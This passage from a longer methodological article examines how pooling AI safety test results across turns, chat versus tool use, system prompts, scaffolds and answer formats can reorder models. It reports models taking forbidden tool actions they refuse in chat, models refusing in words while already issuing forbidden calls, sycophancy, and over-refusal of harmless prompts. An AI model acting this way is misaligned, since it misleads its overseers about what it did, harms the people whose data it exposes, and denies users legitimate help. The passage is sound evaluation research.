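Two models with the same mix of short and long conversations cannot produce a Simpson reversal, but only if the mix matches in the unit that the score counts. When results are pooled by turn, having the same share of long conversations is not enough. If one model's long conversations run for 200 turns and the other's for 50, long conversations make up a larger share of the first model's turns. This can happen even when both models get the same opening messages, if one of them tends to prolong its conversations.

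A test's design can set the weights unintentionally. Each of Salmani and Lewis's complete trees has 2 replies at depth 1, 8 at depth 3, and so on up to 2,048 at depth 11, for a total of 2,730. A score pooled over a whole tree would give 75% of the weight to the deepest level and less than 0.1% to depth 1. In an unbranched conversation with 51 replies, each reply would get about 2%. Salmani and Lewis avoid the problem by reporting a separate rate for each depth.

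### How risk accumulates over a conversation

A small risk on each turn can become a large risk over a whole conversation. If every turn has a probability p of being unsafe, and the turns are independent, a conversation of n turns has at least one unsafe turn with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each turn independently has a 1% chance of an unsafe response, the chance of at least one in a conversation is 4.9% for 5 turns and 39.5% for 50. If people used one model for 5-turn conversations and an identical one for 50-turn conversations, the second would have about eight times the rate of unsafe conversations, even though both would have the same rate of unsafe turns.

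The calculation assumes that the turns are independent, which is doubtful because a model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one. *TRACE* (2026) gives a bound that does not need this assumption. The probability of at least one unsafe turn is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual turns, which here is 50% for 50 turns. It is also at least the highest probability for any one turn, which is 1%. It can fall anywhere in this range, from 1% if one conversation in a hundred is unsafe at every turn and the rest are safe, to 50% if no conversation has more than one unsafe turn.

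In Jamil and Schmitt's data, Claude Opus 4.6 was unsafe in 20.0% of first replies, 52.0% of second replies and 34.6% of third replies. If these were independent, 74.9% of its conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply, but only 58.8% did. Assuming independence gives too high a figure for all eight models, so unsafe replies cluster in the same conversations. Some scenarios may be easier for a model to get wrong, and one unsafe reply may lead to another.

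Besides independence, the formula assumes that the risk is the same on every turn. Researchers who study how long patients survive or machines run before breaking use a quantity called the hazard, and *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies it to conversations. The hazard at a given turn is the probability that a conversation with no earlier failure fails at that turn. In that study, a failure is an answer that departs from an initially correct one under pressure, while in safety tests it would be the first unsafe reply.

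Liao and colleagues recorded when the first unsafe reply occurred in their seven-turn conversations. Of the conversations that became unsafe, 16% did so at the first reply, 40% at the second or third, 28% at the fourth or fifth, and 16% at the sixth or seventh. These shares and the average unsafe rate of 28.1% imply a hazard of about 5% at the first turn, 6% per turn at the second and third, 5% at the fourth and fifth, and 3% at the last two. The risk of a first failure rises a little and then declines.

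This decline may itself result from pooling. The figures combine ten models and 1,300 settings, and the most vulnerable combinations tend to fail early. The remaining conversations increasingly involve safer models or easier settings, so the average hazard can fall even if no model becomes safer as its conversations go on.

Extrapolating from a one-turn test would also have ranked two of the models Liao and colleagues tested in the wrong order. If every turn independently carried the risk measured in the one-turn test, MiniMax-M3 would give at least one unsafe reply in 17% of seven-turn conversations and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 22%. The observed rates were 18.5% and 8.1%, so the estimate was close for MiniMax-M3 but almost three times the observed rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

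One reason may be that a one-turn conversation differs from the first turn of a longer one. About 4.6% of the seven-turn conversations became unsafe at the first reply, compared with 9.8% of the one-turn conversations. The simulated user may have pressed harder when it had only one message.

The falling hazard is compatible with the steady decline in safety that Salmani and Lewis observed over 51 replies. They kept counting after the first unsafe reply, so their rates at late depths include conversations that had first turned unsafe much earlier. At depth 101, 78% of Llama's replies to the medical request were unsafe, so at least 78% of those conversations had contained an unsafe reply by then. The rate at that depth does not show how many others had contained an unsafe reply earlier but had since returned to safe ones.

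## Pooling chat and tool-use tests

Models often carry out requests when they have tools that they would refuse in chat, and this gap is much larger for some models than for others. The mix of chat and tool tests can therefore determine which model gets the better pooled score.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured chat and tool-use behaviour on matched requests. They wrote 2,304 prompts in groups of three. Each group contains the same request in plain chat, with tools available, and with both tools and extra pressure to comply. The requests cover finance, healthcare, education and law. Half are harmful, which gives 384 harmful groups for each of the five open-weight models in the study.

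Each field has five tools, such as one that retrieves a patient's record and one that places a trade. The test records the calls a model makes but does not run them. Twenty fixed rules flag forbidden actions, such as asking for protected health information or filling in an approval field with a note to skip approval. The rules wrongly flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless tool runs, depending on the model. For the chat runs, Claude Opus 5 judged whether the model had refused, and its labels matched those of Claude Fable 5 on 97.4% of a sample of 538.

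| Model | Refuses in chat | Fails to refuse in chat | Forbidden action with tools | Forbidden action with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 24.7% | 54.4% | 67.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 33.3% | 11.2% | 14.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 36.7% | 17.2% | 15.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 56.5% | 35.4% | 44.8% |

If failing to refuse counts as unsafe in chat, Llama is the safest model in chat and Command R is the safest with tools. Qwen falls from second place to last. Five of the ten pairs of models switch order between chat and the ordinary tool setting.

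A refusal in chat is weak evidence of what a model will do with tools. Of the harmful requests that Qwen refused in chat, 52% led to a forbidden action when it had tools. The rates in the table imply about 62% for the requests it had not refused, which is only a modest difference. In one run, Gemma wrote that it could not quietly pull a patient's full record, but called the tool that retrieves it in the same response.

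### Three pairs of models

Whether Qwen or Mistral ranks as safer overall depends on how chat and tool use are weighted. Qwen is safer in chat by 31.8 points, and Mistral is safer with tools by 19.0. Their pooled rates are equal when tool use makes up 31.8 / (31.8 + 19.0), or about 63%, of the mix. Qwen has the lower pooled rate when the share of tool use is smaller than that, and Mistral does when it is larger.

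The benchmark's mix is close to this point, because two of its three settings have tools. Averaging all three settings puts Mistral ahead, with 46% to Qwen's 49%. Averaging only chat and the ordinary tool setting puts Qwen ahead, with 40% to Mistral's 46%. Gupta and colleagues report the settings separately, so their conclusions do not depend on which settings are averaged, but anyone condensing their data into one number would have to choose.

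The flip point is also uncertain because the rates used to calculate it are uncertain. The same study includes three follow-up experiments on the models' internal workings, each with its own baseline rates. In all three, Mistral is safer than Qwen with tools, by 13.5 to 27 points, which puts the flip point between 54% and 70%.

Llama and Qwen could produce a Simpson reversal. Llama has the lower rate in both settings, by 0.7 points in chat and 25.5 points with tools. The study itself could not reverse them, because every model ran on the same prompts. Suppose instead that the scores came from records of real use, and that 90% of Llama's harmful requests came with tools but only 10% of Qwen's did:

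- Llama: 0.1 × 24.0% + 0.9 × 28.9% = 28.4%
- Qwen: 0.9 × 24.7% + 0.1 × 54.4% = 27.7%

Qwen now looks slightly safer, although a user who switched from Qwen to Llama would face less risk in either setting. These mixes are invented, and the order reverses only when the two models' shares of tool use are very different. Even if people used Llama only with tools, Qwen would look safer only if fewer than about 14% of its cases involved tools. If each model's share of tool use is drawn uniformly at random, the order reverses in about 6% of draws, compared with 36% for the invented models A and B earlier.

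At these rates, pooling cannot reverse the order of Command R and Mistral, whatever each model's mix of chat and tool use, because Command R's worst rate (33.3%, in chat) is below Mistral's best (35.4%, with tools). But the margin is small, and in the follow-up experiments Mistral's rate with tools is between 27% and 32.5%. With those rates, pooling could reverse the order if people used Command R almost entirely for chat and Mistral almost entirely with tools.

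### How much the comparisons can bear

The comparison between Llama and Qwen has the weakest evidence. Their chat rates differ by 0.7 points, while the 95% intervals for the refusal rates extend up to 5 points either way, so Qwen may well be safer in chat. If it is, the pair's ranking would depend on how the chat and tool-use tests are weighted, and this would not be a case of Simpson's paradox.

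Llama's rate with tools is even less settled. It is 28.9% in the main results but 45%, 52% and 61% in the three follow-up experiments, where Qwen's is 46%, 54% and 50%. The two models are about equally unsafe with tools in the first two follow-ups, and Llama is worse in the third. Some of the follow-up prompts may have included the extra pressure, but that would not explain Llama's higher rates there, since pressure did not change its rate in the main results.

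A separate test also found a high rate for Llama. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B requests for bank transfers, with a limit of $1,000 per transaction and a ban on splitting larger sums. The prompts were identical with and without a transfer tool. Without it, Llama never proposed breaking the rules, while Mistral did so in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of prompt. (The paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text, which its results contradict for Mistral.) With the tool, the share of cases in which each model broke the rules or tried to was as follows:

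| Type of prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Request that needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Averaged over the five types, Llama's unsafe rate is 57% with tools and 0% in text, while Mistral's is 35% with tools and about 8% in text, so the flip point is a tool share of about 26%. In Gupta and colleagues' main results, Llama is safer than Mistral in both settings. In their follow-up experiments, Mistral is safer with tools, as Yu and colleagues also found. The two studies used different tasks, so their results need not match, but together they are a good reason not to rely on the 28.9% figure alone.

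Even if the rates were exact, adding chat failures to forbidden actions would involve a judgement about harm. The pooled rate treats a reply that goes along with a harmful request as equally bad as a forbidden action, which could expose somebody's medical record. If a tester counts a forbidden action as three times as bad as a chat failure, the flip point for Qwen and Mistral falls from 63% to 36%, and at ten times as bad it falls to 14%.

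The two measures also miss different kinds of unsafe behaviour. In a tool run, only a forbidden call counts as unsafe, so a model that writes harmful advice and calls nothing passes. Three of the five models have a lower unsafe rate with tools than in chat, but tools didn't necessarily make them safer. Command R's rate, for instance, is low partly because it seldom calls a tool. Gupta and colleagues add that their tool prompts are also worded differently from the chat prompts, often naming the tool to use. They therefore can't attribute the whole change in behaviour to the tools.

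### Separating the tools from the prompt

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the user's request fixed and changed only the text around it. In chat format, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received its default system prompt and the request. Agent format added a description of the model's role, instructions for using tools, and the tools' specifications. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 58% in chat format to 3% in agent format. The paper reports this drop for only one small model.

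To find out which part of the agent format mattered, the researchers measured a signal inside the model that tends to be stronger when it is about to refuse. They compared random pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. In chat format, the harmful request had the stronger signal in 92.7% of pairs, but with the full agent format this fell to 74.0%. Rewriting the tool specifications from a structured code format into plain text raised it to 88.5%, even though the model received the same information about what the tools do. Lengthening the chat prompt to match the agent prompt barely lowered the chat figure. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. A tester who describes tools in plain text may therefore be testing a different context from one who uses the structured format, although both would label it "with tools". These percentages describe the internal signal, which is related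 to refusal but is not a direct count of unsafe results.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) breaks the change into steps for eight open-weight models. It uses harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public test set in which each task comes with tools that could carry it out. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model did not refuse in three of the paper's five conditions. In the middle condition, the model could see the tools but was told to reply in words.

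| Model | Chat | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to act with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.2% | 17.4% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.9% | 25.6% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2% | 27.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.5% | 20.9% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9% | 60.5% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.5% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.8% | 35.8% | 39.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 27.5% | 46.5% | 54.6% |

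A system prompt that encouraged tool use, with no tools present, had little consistent effect on refusals. Making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop in refusals, depending on the model. A test that shows the model tools it is not supposed to use is therefore a separate context from both chat and tool use.

A model's rank in chat poorly predicts its rank with tools. Between the first and last columns, 11 of the 28 pairs of models switch order, and the correlation between the ranks is only 0.24. Most of the models are so close together in chat that a small share of tool tasks outweighs the difference. Qwen3-32B leads Gemma-4-12B by 3.3 points in chat but trails it by 48.5 points when told to act, so Gemma has the lower pooled rate once tool tasks exceed about 6% of the mix. If the 3.3-point gap is due to chance, Gemma may be ahead at any mix.

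These figures have the same weakness as those of Gupta and colleagues, since a classifier scored the chat replies while the tool runs were scored by the calls they contained. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using GPT-5.2 to judge in every case whether the model had refused. It tested 11 models on harmful requests that came with an image, such as a picture of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. The tools could only examine the image, for example by zooming in or reading text, so any harm still came from the written answer.

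Every model refused less often with tools, and each model's average failure rate rose by 2.3 to 12.6 percentage points. But only 4 of the 55 pairs of models switched order, including the top two. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools (13.6%, against 14.6% for GPT-5.4), and GPT-5.4 had the lowest with them (16.8%, against 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6). Rankings changed much more in the other studies, possibly because their tools could carry out the harm or because they scored the two settings differently. None of these studies separates the two explanations.

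A stable ranking does not rule out a Simpson reversal. The same data contain a firmer candidate than Llama and Qwen:

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 28.5% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6% | 39.8% |

Qwen3-VL is safer in both settings, by 6.1 and 2.9 points, but its rate with tools is higher than Gemini's without them. If 90% of Qwen3-VL's cases and 10% of Gemini's had tools, the pooled rates would be 36.1% for Qwen3-VL and 35.1% for Gemini, and Gemini would appear safer. These mixes are again hypothetical, but here the same judge applied the same criterion throughout.

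### Tool tests under different system prompts

A tool-use score can pool very different conditions. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models of early 2026 under three system prompts. The neutral prompt described the model's job and told it to use the available tools. To this, the safety prompt added an instruction to check that each action was authorised, and the tool-encouraging prompt added one to call tools early and often. All of the study's runs had tools, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as posing each request both in chat and with tools.

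The study covers 17,420 runs in six fields, from pharmaceuticals to computer infrastructure. In 13,533 of them the user asked for something forbidden, and the rest were legitimate requests, included as a check. Under fixed rules, a run counted as unsafe if the model attempted a forbidden call, even if another system would have blocked it. The table gives the share of safe runs among the forbidden requests, and its last column is the unweighted average of the other three.

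| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 40% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 36% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 33% |

Claude ranks first under every prompt, so it would stay first however the prompts were weighted. The order of the other models changes a lot between prompts. GPT-5.2 is second with the safety prompt and fifth with the tool-encouraging one, while DeepSeek goes from last to second. Eight of the 15 pairs of models switch order at least once. Some of these switches involve gaps of one to three points, which are within the margin of error, but others involve gaps far outside it.

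GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek have similar averages, 40% and 36%, but which one does better depends on the system prompt. GPT-5.2 leads by 35 points with the safety prompt, and DeepSeek leads by 34 with the tool-encouraging one. In a mix of just those two prompts, the overall lead switches when each makes up almost exactly half. A company usually writes its own system prompt, so it can use the column for the prompt closest to its own and ignore the average.

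DeepSeek's figures should be read with some caution. It did better with the tool-encouraging prompt mainly because it called tools less often, which Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain. The rules also flagged 14.2% of its runs on legitimate requests, compared with at most 4.5% for any other model. They estimate that correcting for these false alarms could raise DeepSeek's safe rate under the neutral prompt from 21% to as much as 35%, which might lift it from last place to second.

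The ranking of the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested also changes with the system prompt. With a neutral prompt, Llama took a forbidden action on 37% of the requests it had refused in chat, and Mistral on 25%. With a safety prompt, the rates were 11% for Llama and 23% for Mistral.

Within a tool run, the ranking can also depend on whether the tester scores the model's words or its actions. Cartagena and Teixeira checked both the final written reply and the tool calls in each run. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs, but in 211 of those (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. For Claude, the share was 7%. Some of these refusals may still have been protective, since a model can fetch private data and then decline to pass it on. But the forbidden request had already gone out, and a tester who read only the replies would have counted all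 266 runs as safe.

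## How weights across categories, scaffolds and answer formats change the verdict

Running every model on the same cases rules out a Simpson reversal, but a pooled score can still mislead. The choice of weights can decide which model ranks first. And if changing the test conditions improves some results and worsens others, the average may hardly change.

### Weighting by item or by category

A tester whose cases fall into several categories can average them in two common ways. Item weighting counts every case equally, so a category's weight is its share of the test set. Category weighting computes a score for each category first and then averages those scores, so each category counts equally however many cases it has. In this invented example, models E and F run on the same 10,000 harmful requests, and the two methods pick different winners:

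| | Fraud (8,000 requests) | Self-harm (1,500) | Weapons (500) | Unsafe rate by item | Unsafe rate by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 2% | 10% | 20% | 4.1% | 10.7% |
| Model F | 5% | 8% | 8% | 5.6% | 7.0% |

E is safer when every request counts equally because four fifths of the requests are about fraud, E's best category. F is safer when every category counts equally because weapons requests then have a third of the weight instead of a twentieth, so one weapons request counts as much as 16 fraud requests.

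Neither method is neutral, because item weights depend on how many cases were collected in each category and category weights depend on how the categories were drawn up. If the tester split fraud into five categories, each with the same unsafe rates as before, there would be seven in total and E would lead again, with an average unsafe rate of 5.7% against 5.9%. Category weighting also makes the score less precise, because small categories count for more. In this example it more than triples E's standard error.

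*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) provides evidence from tests of capability rather than safety. The researchers combined 54 existing benchmarks and used a language model to label each question by subject, with about 87% accuracy. They ran 15 open-weight models on a selection of the questions. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) swapped order between Science and Art & Sports. That count includes swaps between models that are nearly tied.

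The researchers also drew test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, two of which copied the subject mix of well-known evaluations. A model's accuracy in English varied by 3.4 points on average, depending on how they drew the questions. When they built a test for a legal chatbot, the top two models from their general test swapped places. Safety rankings can change for the same arithmetic reason, though they may be more or less sensitive to the mix of questions.

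### Four benchmarks and three scaffolds

The most detailed safety evidence comes from Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, whose October revision analyses 60,112 scored runs. A scaffold is a program that wraps a model, for instance by giving it tools or by splitting a task into several calls. Gringras ran six models directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and tool calls. The only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt, and the model used one in about a quarter of the runs.
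- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- Map-reduce has the model break the question into sub-questions and answer each one separately. A final call sees the original question and combines the answers.

The runs covered four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about two people from different groups. In half of the questions, the text identifies which person is meant. In the other half it does not, so the right answer is "unknown". TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the sycophancy benchmark, a user makes their opinion clear, and the model's answer counts as safe if it does not simply agree. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test refusals, with 125 harmful prompts that a model should refuse and 375 harmless ones that it should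 answer.

The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of safe results under each scaffold, compared with direct use. A negative number means the scaffold was less safe. The last row is an unweighted average of the four benchmarks.

| | Questions | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
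| Refusals | 500 | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Pooled by item | | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |
| Benchmarks weighted equally | | −1.1 | −0.5 | −5.2 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 2 points as negligible. The pooled effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both meet that standard, with intervals narrow enough to support this. But the result holds only for this mix of questions. Only four of the two scaffolds' eight separate effects meet the same standard. A company worried about biased answers would care much more about the multi-agent scaffold's 7.6-point loss on BBQ than about its pooled loss of 0.8 points.

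Map-reduce is harmful under either weighting, but the size of the effect depends on the weights and on which models are in the average. Without Claude Opus 4.6, the pooled loss is 5.6 points instead of 7.3. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus, so leaving Opus out also guards against the software suiting that model better than the others.

Weighting by benchmark instead of by item can also change the order of two models. In direct use, GPT-5.2 has a pooled safe rate of 73.4% and Mistral Large 2 has 72.9%. GPT-5.2 does better on the three multiple-choice benchmarks combined (77.4% against 71.6%), but the published rates imply that it trails by more than 20 points on the refusal benchmark, mostly because it refuses so many harmless prompts. The refusal benchmark has 19% of the questions, so counting all four benchmarks equally would raise its weight to 25% and put Mistral ahead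 by about one point. Both overall gaps could be due to chance, so it is fairest to treat the two models as tied overall, though they differ greatly in where they fail.

In one of the study's comparisons, the models have different mixes of benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest pooled rate in direct use, 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Opus. But Gringras had to exclude Gemini's sycophancy results because the provider had served a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sycophancy is by far the hardest of the four benchmarks, with an average safe rate of 34%, so leaving it out raises Gemini's average. On the three benchmarks that both models have, Opus scores about 94%, roughly four points above Gemini. Gringras labels Gemini's figure as covering three benchmarks, but anyone who ranked the models by the pooled column alone would wrongly put Gemini first.

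### Effects that cancel

Map-reduce appears to have no effect on sycophancy when the results are pooled, with a change of less than half a point, but the separate results for the five models with valid data look quite different. The table shows the share of answers that did not simply agree with the user, so higher is better.

| | Direct use | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
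| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Opus gets much worse, dropping from first place to third, while Llama gets much better, and the two changes almost cancel. Each model has about 500 questions in each condition, so neither change is likely to be due to chance. The bottom row would badly mislead a company that uses either model.

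Gringras suggests an explanation, based on an analysis he did not plan in advance. When a model splits up a question, it sometimes copies the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus did this for 50% of the questions and Llama for 26%. When Opus copied them, 19% of its answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 46% when it did not, which is close to its 49% in direct use. Gringras does not claim that the copying causes the sycophancy, because the two groups contain different questions, and those that lead a model to mention the user's politics may be harder anyway.

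Effects can also cancel within one benchmark. Map-reduce seems to improve performance on the refusal benchmark, by 6.7 points on cases with a usable result in both conditions and 8.4 points on all analysed results. The gain comes from harmless prompts. GPT-5.2, for example, wrongly refused 57% of them in direct use and 37% with map-reduce. But Llama's refusal rate on harmful prompts also fell, from 94% to 83%.

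Harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by three to one in this benchmark, so weighting every item equally favours a model that refuses less. With map-reduce, wrongful refusals fell by 13.7 points across the models and the overall score rose by 8.4 points, which implies that correct refusals fell by about 7 or 8 points. Map-reduce would therefore lower the overall score only if harmful prompts had more than about 65% of the weight. Someone who considers one answer about weapons as bad as several needless refusals could reasonably give them that much.

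The multi-agent scaffold shows a similar split on BBQ. Accuracy rises from 96.8% to 98.6% when the text does not say who is meant, but falls from 84.9% to 67.9% when it does. The critic seems to make models so wary of bias that they answer "unknown" even when the text gives the answer. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls constant and changed only the instructions. Telling the models firmly to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy for all six, by 2 to 22 points, and most of the loss was on questions that the text answers.

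In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found a loss on the other half of BBQ. They trained three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) to give fairer answers about gender, then tested whether this affected other kinds of bias. Pooled accuracy still improved significantly for every characteristic in all three models, by an average of 14.5 points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. A developer who looked only at these pooled figures would conclude that training on gender had helped everyone.

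The gains came mostly from questions with a clear answer. On ambiguous questions, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, and in Llama it also fell on sexual orientation and disability. A model that answers an ambiguous question wrongly has picked one of two people without evidence, which is close to the harm the benchmark is meant to detect.

Paraschou and colleagues call their findings an example of Simpson's paradox, but they are not one in the sense used here, because accuracy fell on only one half of the questions. The pooled change is the average of a gain on one half and a loss on the other, so a large enough gain hides the loss.

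Part of the pooled gain may also come from Mistral following the answer format more often, rather than from fairer answers. Before training, Mistral often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed. After training, its share of valid replies rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the characteristic. Llama and Qwen already followed the instruction almost every time, so better formatting cannot explain their gains.

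### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

The answer format is another condition that a score can pool or leave unstated. To measure its effect, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in two forms, once with answer options and once without. The share of safe or correct answers changed as follows:

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
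| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, models look 5 to 20 points safer when they answer in their own words than when they choose a letter. This does not show that they are safer, because the scoring changed along with the models' behaviour. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The drop on MMLU suggests that the judge was not lenient about everything, but each benchmark had its own judging instructions, so the judge may still have been lenient on the safety questions. The near-zero result for facts about AI does little to settle this, because it rests on only ten questions and its interval runs from −16 to +15.

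The effect of answer format varies between models, so the format can change their order. On the 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scores 57.1% with options and 60.0% without, while Opus scores 42.1% and 75.0%. GPT-5.2 leads by 15 points with options and trails by 15 without, so the two models tie when the formats have equal weight. Gringras cites this pair as evidence that the format can reorder models, but GPT-5.2's lead with options is doubtful. In the main study, which used 500 multiple-choice questions, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5% in direct use. GPT-5.2's lead may therefore be specific to the smaller set of questions, in which case Opus is ahead in both formats.

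Format also explains part of the damage that map-reduce seems to do. When a model breaks a multiple-choice question into sub-questions, it usually leaves out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 questions, about half of them with answer options, through the scaffold. At each of the three later steps where the model answers sub-questions, at most 5 of the inputs still included options. The model therefore answers the sub-questions as if they were open-ended, and in the final call it has to fit those answers to options it didn't have when it wrote them.

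To test this, Gringras put the options back into every sub-question for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama. Gringras also added an instruction to consider the options, so restoring them may not explain the whole recovery. The result was similar in a smaller check on 50 BBQ questions, where DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 with a version from LangChain, a widely used software toolkit, that shows the original question at every step.

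The 7.3-point loss is therefore a real result for multiple-choice tests run through this scaffold, but a poor estimate of map-reduce's general effect on safety. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and they supply 81% of the results. People who use such a system at work rarely list answer options in their questions. A test set with more open-ended questions might show a much smaller loss, or none.

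How unreadable answers are scored also affects the size of the loss. With map-reduce, the program could not extract an answer from 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice replies, compared with 0.3% in direct use. Gringras counts these replies as unsafe, which gives Opus a loss of 14.7 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Excluding them would reduce the loss to 10.7 points.

### How far a composite score can be trusted

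Gringras also estimated whether a model's average over these tests says much about how it would do on other tests of the same kind. The estimate is called a generalizability coefficient, or G. It treats the four benchmarks and the four ways of running the models as samples from a larger pool of similar ones, and splits the variation in the models' average scores into two parts:

G = lasting differences between models / (lasting differences + differences due to the particular tests)

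Both parts are variances. G is roughly the correlation expected between the models' averages on two sets of benchmarks and scaffolds. If G is 1, a new set would give the models the same relative scores. If it is 0, a model's average on one set doesn't help predict how it would compare with the others on a new set.

Gringras's estimate is low, at 0.251. It implies that lasting differences between the models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while the choice of tests adds differences of about 4.5 points. Most of the variation from the choice of tests arises because different models are good at different benchmarks. Scaffolds matter less on average, but their effect can be large in individual cases. For example, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varies by 47.5 points depending on the scaffold.

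The 95% interval for G is wide, from 0 to 0.879, mainly because the estimate comes from only five models. Gringras left out Gemini for lack of sycophancy data. He calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing five models at random from these five, with repeats allowed, and recomputing G each time. About a third of the draws leave out any given model, so one unusual model can change the result a lot. G was above 0.70 in 18% of the draws.

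At the bottom of this interval, a composite score would be useless for predicting results on other tests, and at the top it would be very good. The data are consistent with both, so 0.251 does not prove that composite scores fail, and 0.879 is not evidence that they work. Gringras concludes only that the evidence is too weak to justify basing a release decision on one composite score. This is sensible, because the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to rely on the score.

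An earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave G as 0.000 and claimed that no composite safety score from these data had any reliability. The revision withdraws that claim. Gringras still gets 0.00 when he restores the data he excluded, including the sycophancy results from the wrong Gemini model. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark gives 0.58, and a method that can include Gemini despite its missing results gives 0.37. All these estimates have intervals that start at 0 and reach at least 0.75. The post also put the format difference on BBQ at 16.2 points, compared with 4.8 in the revision.

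G measures how well a score carries over to other tests, so if a company cared about exactly these four benchmarks in these proportions, the pooled score would be the right summary even if G were 0. Few companies are in that position, since the proportions mostly reflect how many questions came from each benchmark. Gringras calculates that G would rise to about 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds, because the peculiarities of individual tests would average out. That projection starts from the same uncertain estimate of G, and narrowing the interval would mostly require testing more models.

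## Metrics that are not averages, such as pooled AUROC

Testers rank both models and detectors of unsafe behaviour. A detector scores a prompt, a reply or a whole transcript, giving higher scores to cases that look worse. It can be a second language model or a probe, a small classifier that uses the monitored model's internal activations. Testers usually summarise a detector's quality by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

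Using the same cases for every model rules out a Simpson reversal in unsafe rates, but not in AUROC, because AUROC is an average over pairs of cases. When two detectors score the same cases, the one with the higher AUROC in every context can have the lower pooled AUROC.

### Pairs that cross contexts

Suppose the cases come from two contexts, chat (1) and agent runs (2), where an agent run is a task that the model carries out with tools. Let b₁ and b₂ be the shares of the bad cases that come from each context, and g₁ and g₂ the shares of the good cases. Let P₁₂ be the probability that a bad case from chat outscores a good case from an agent run, and define the other three combinations in the same way. Then

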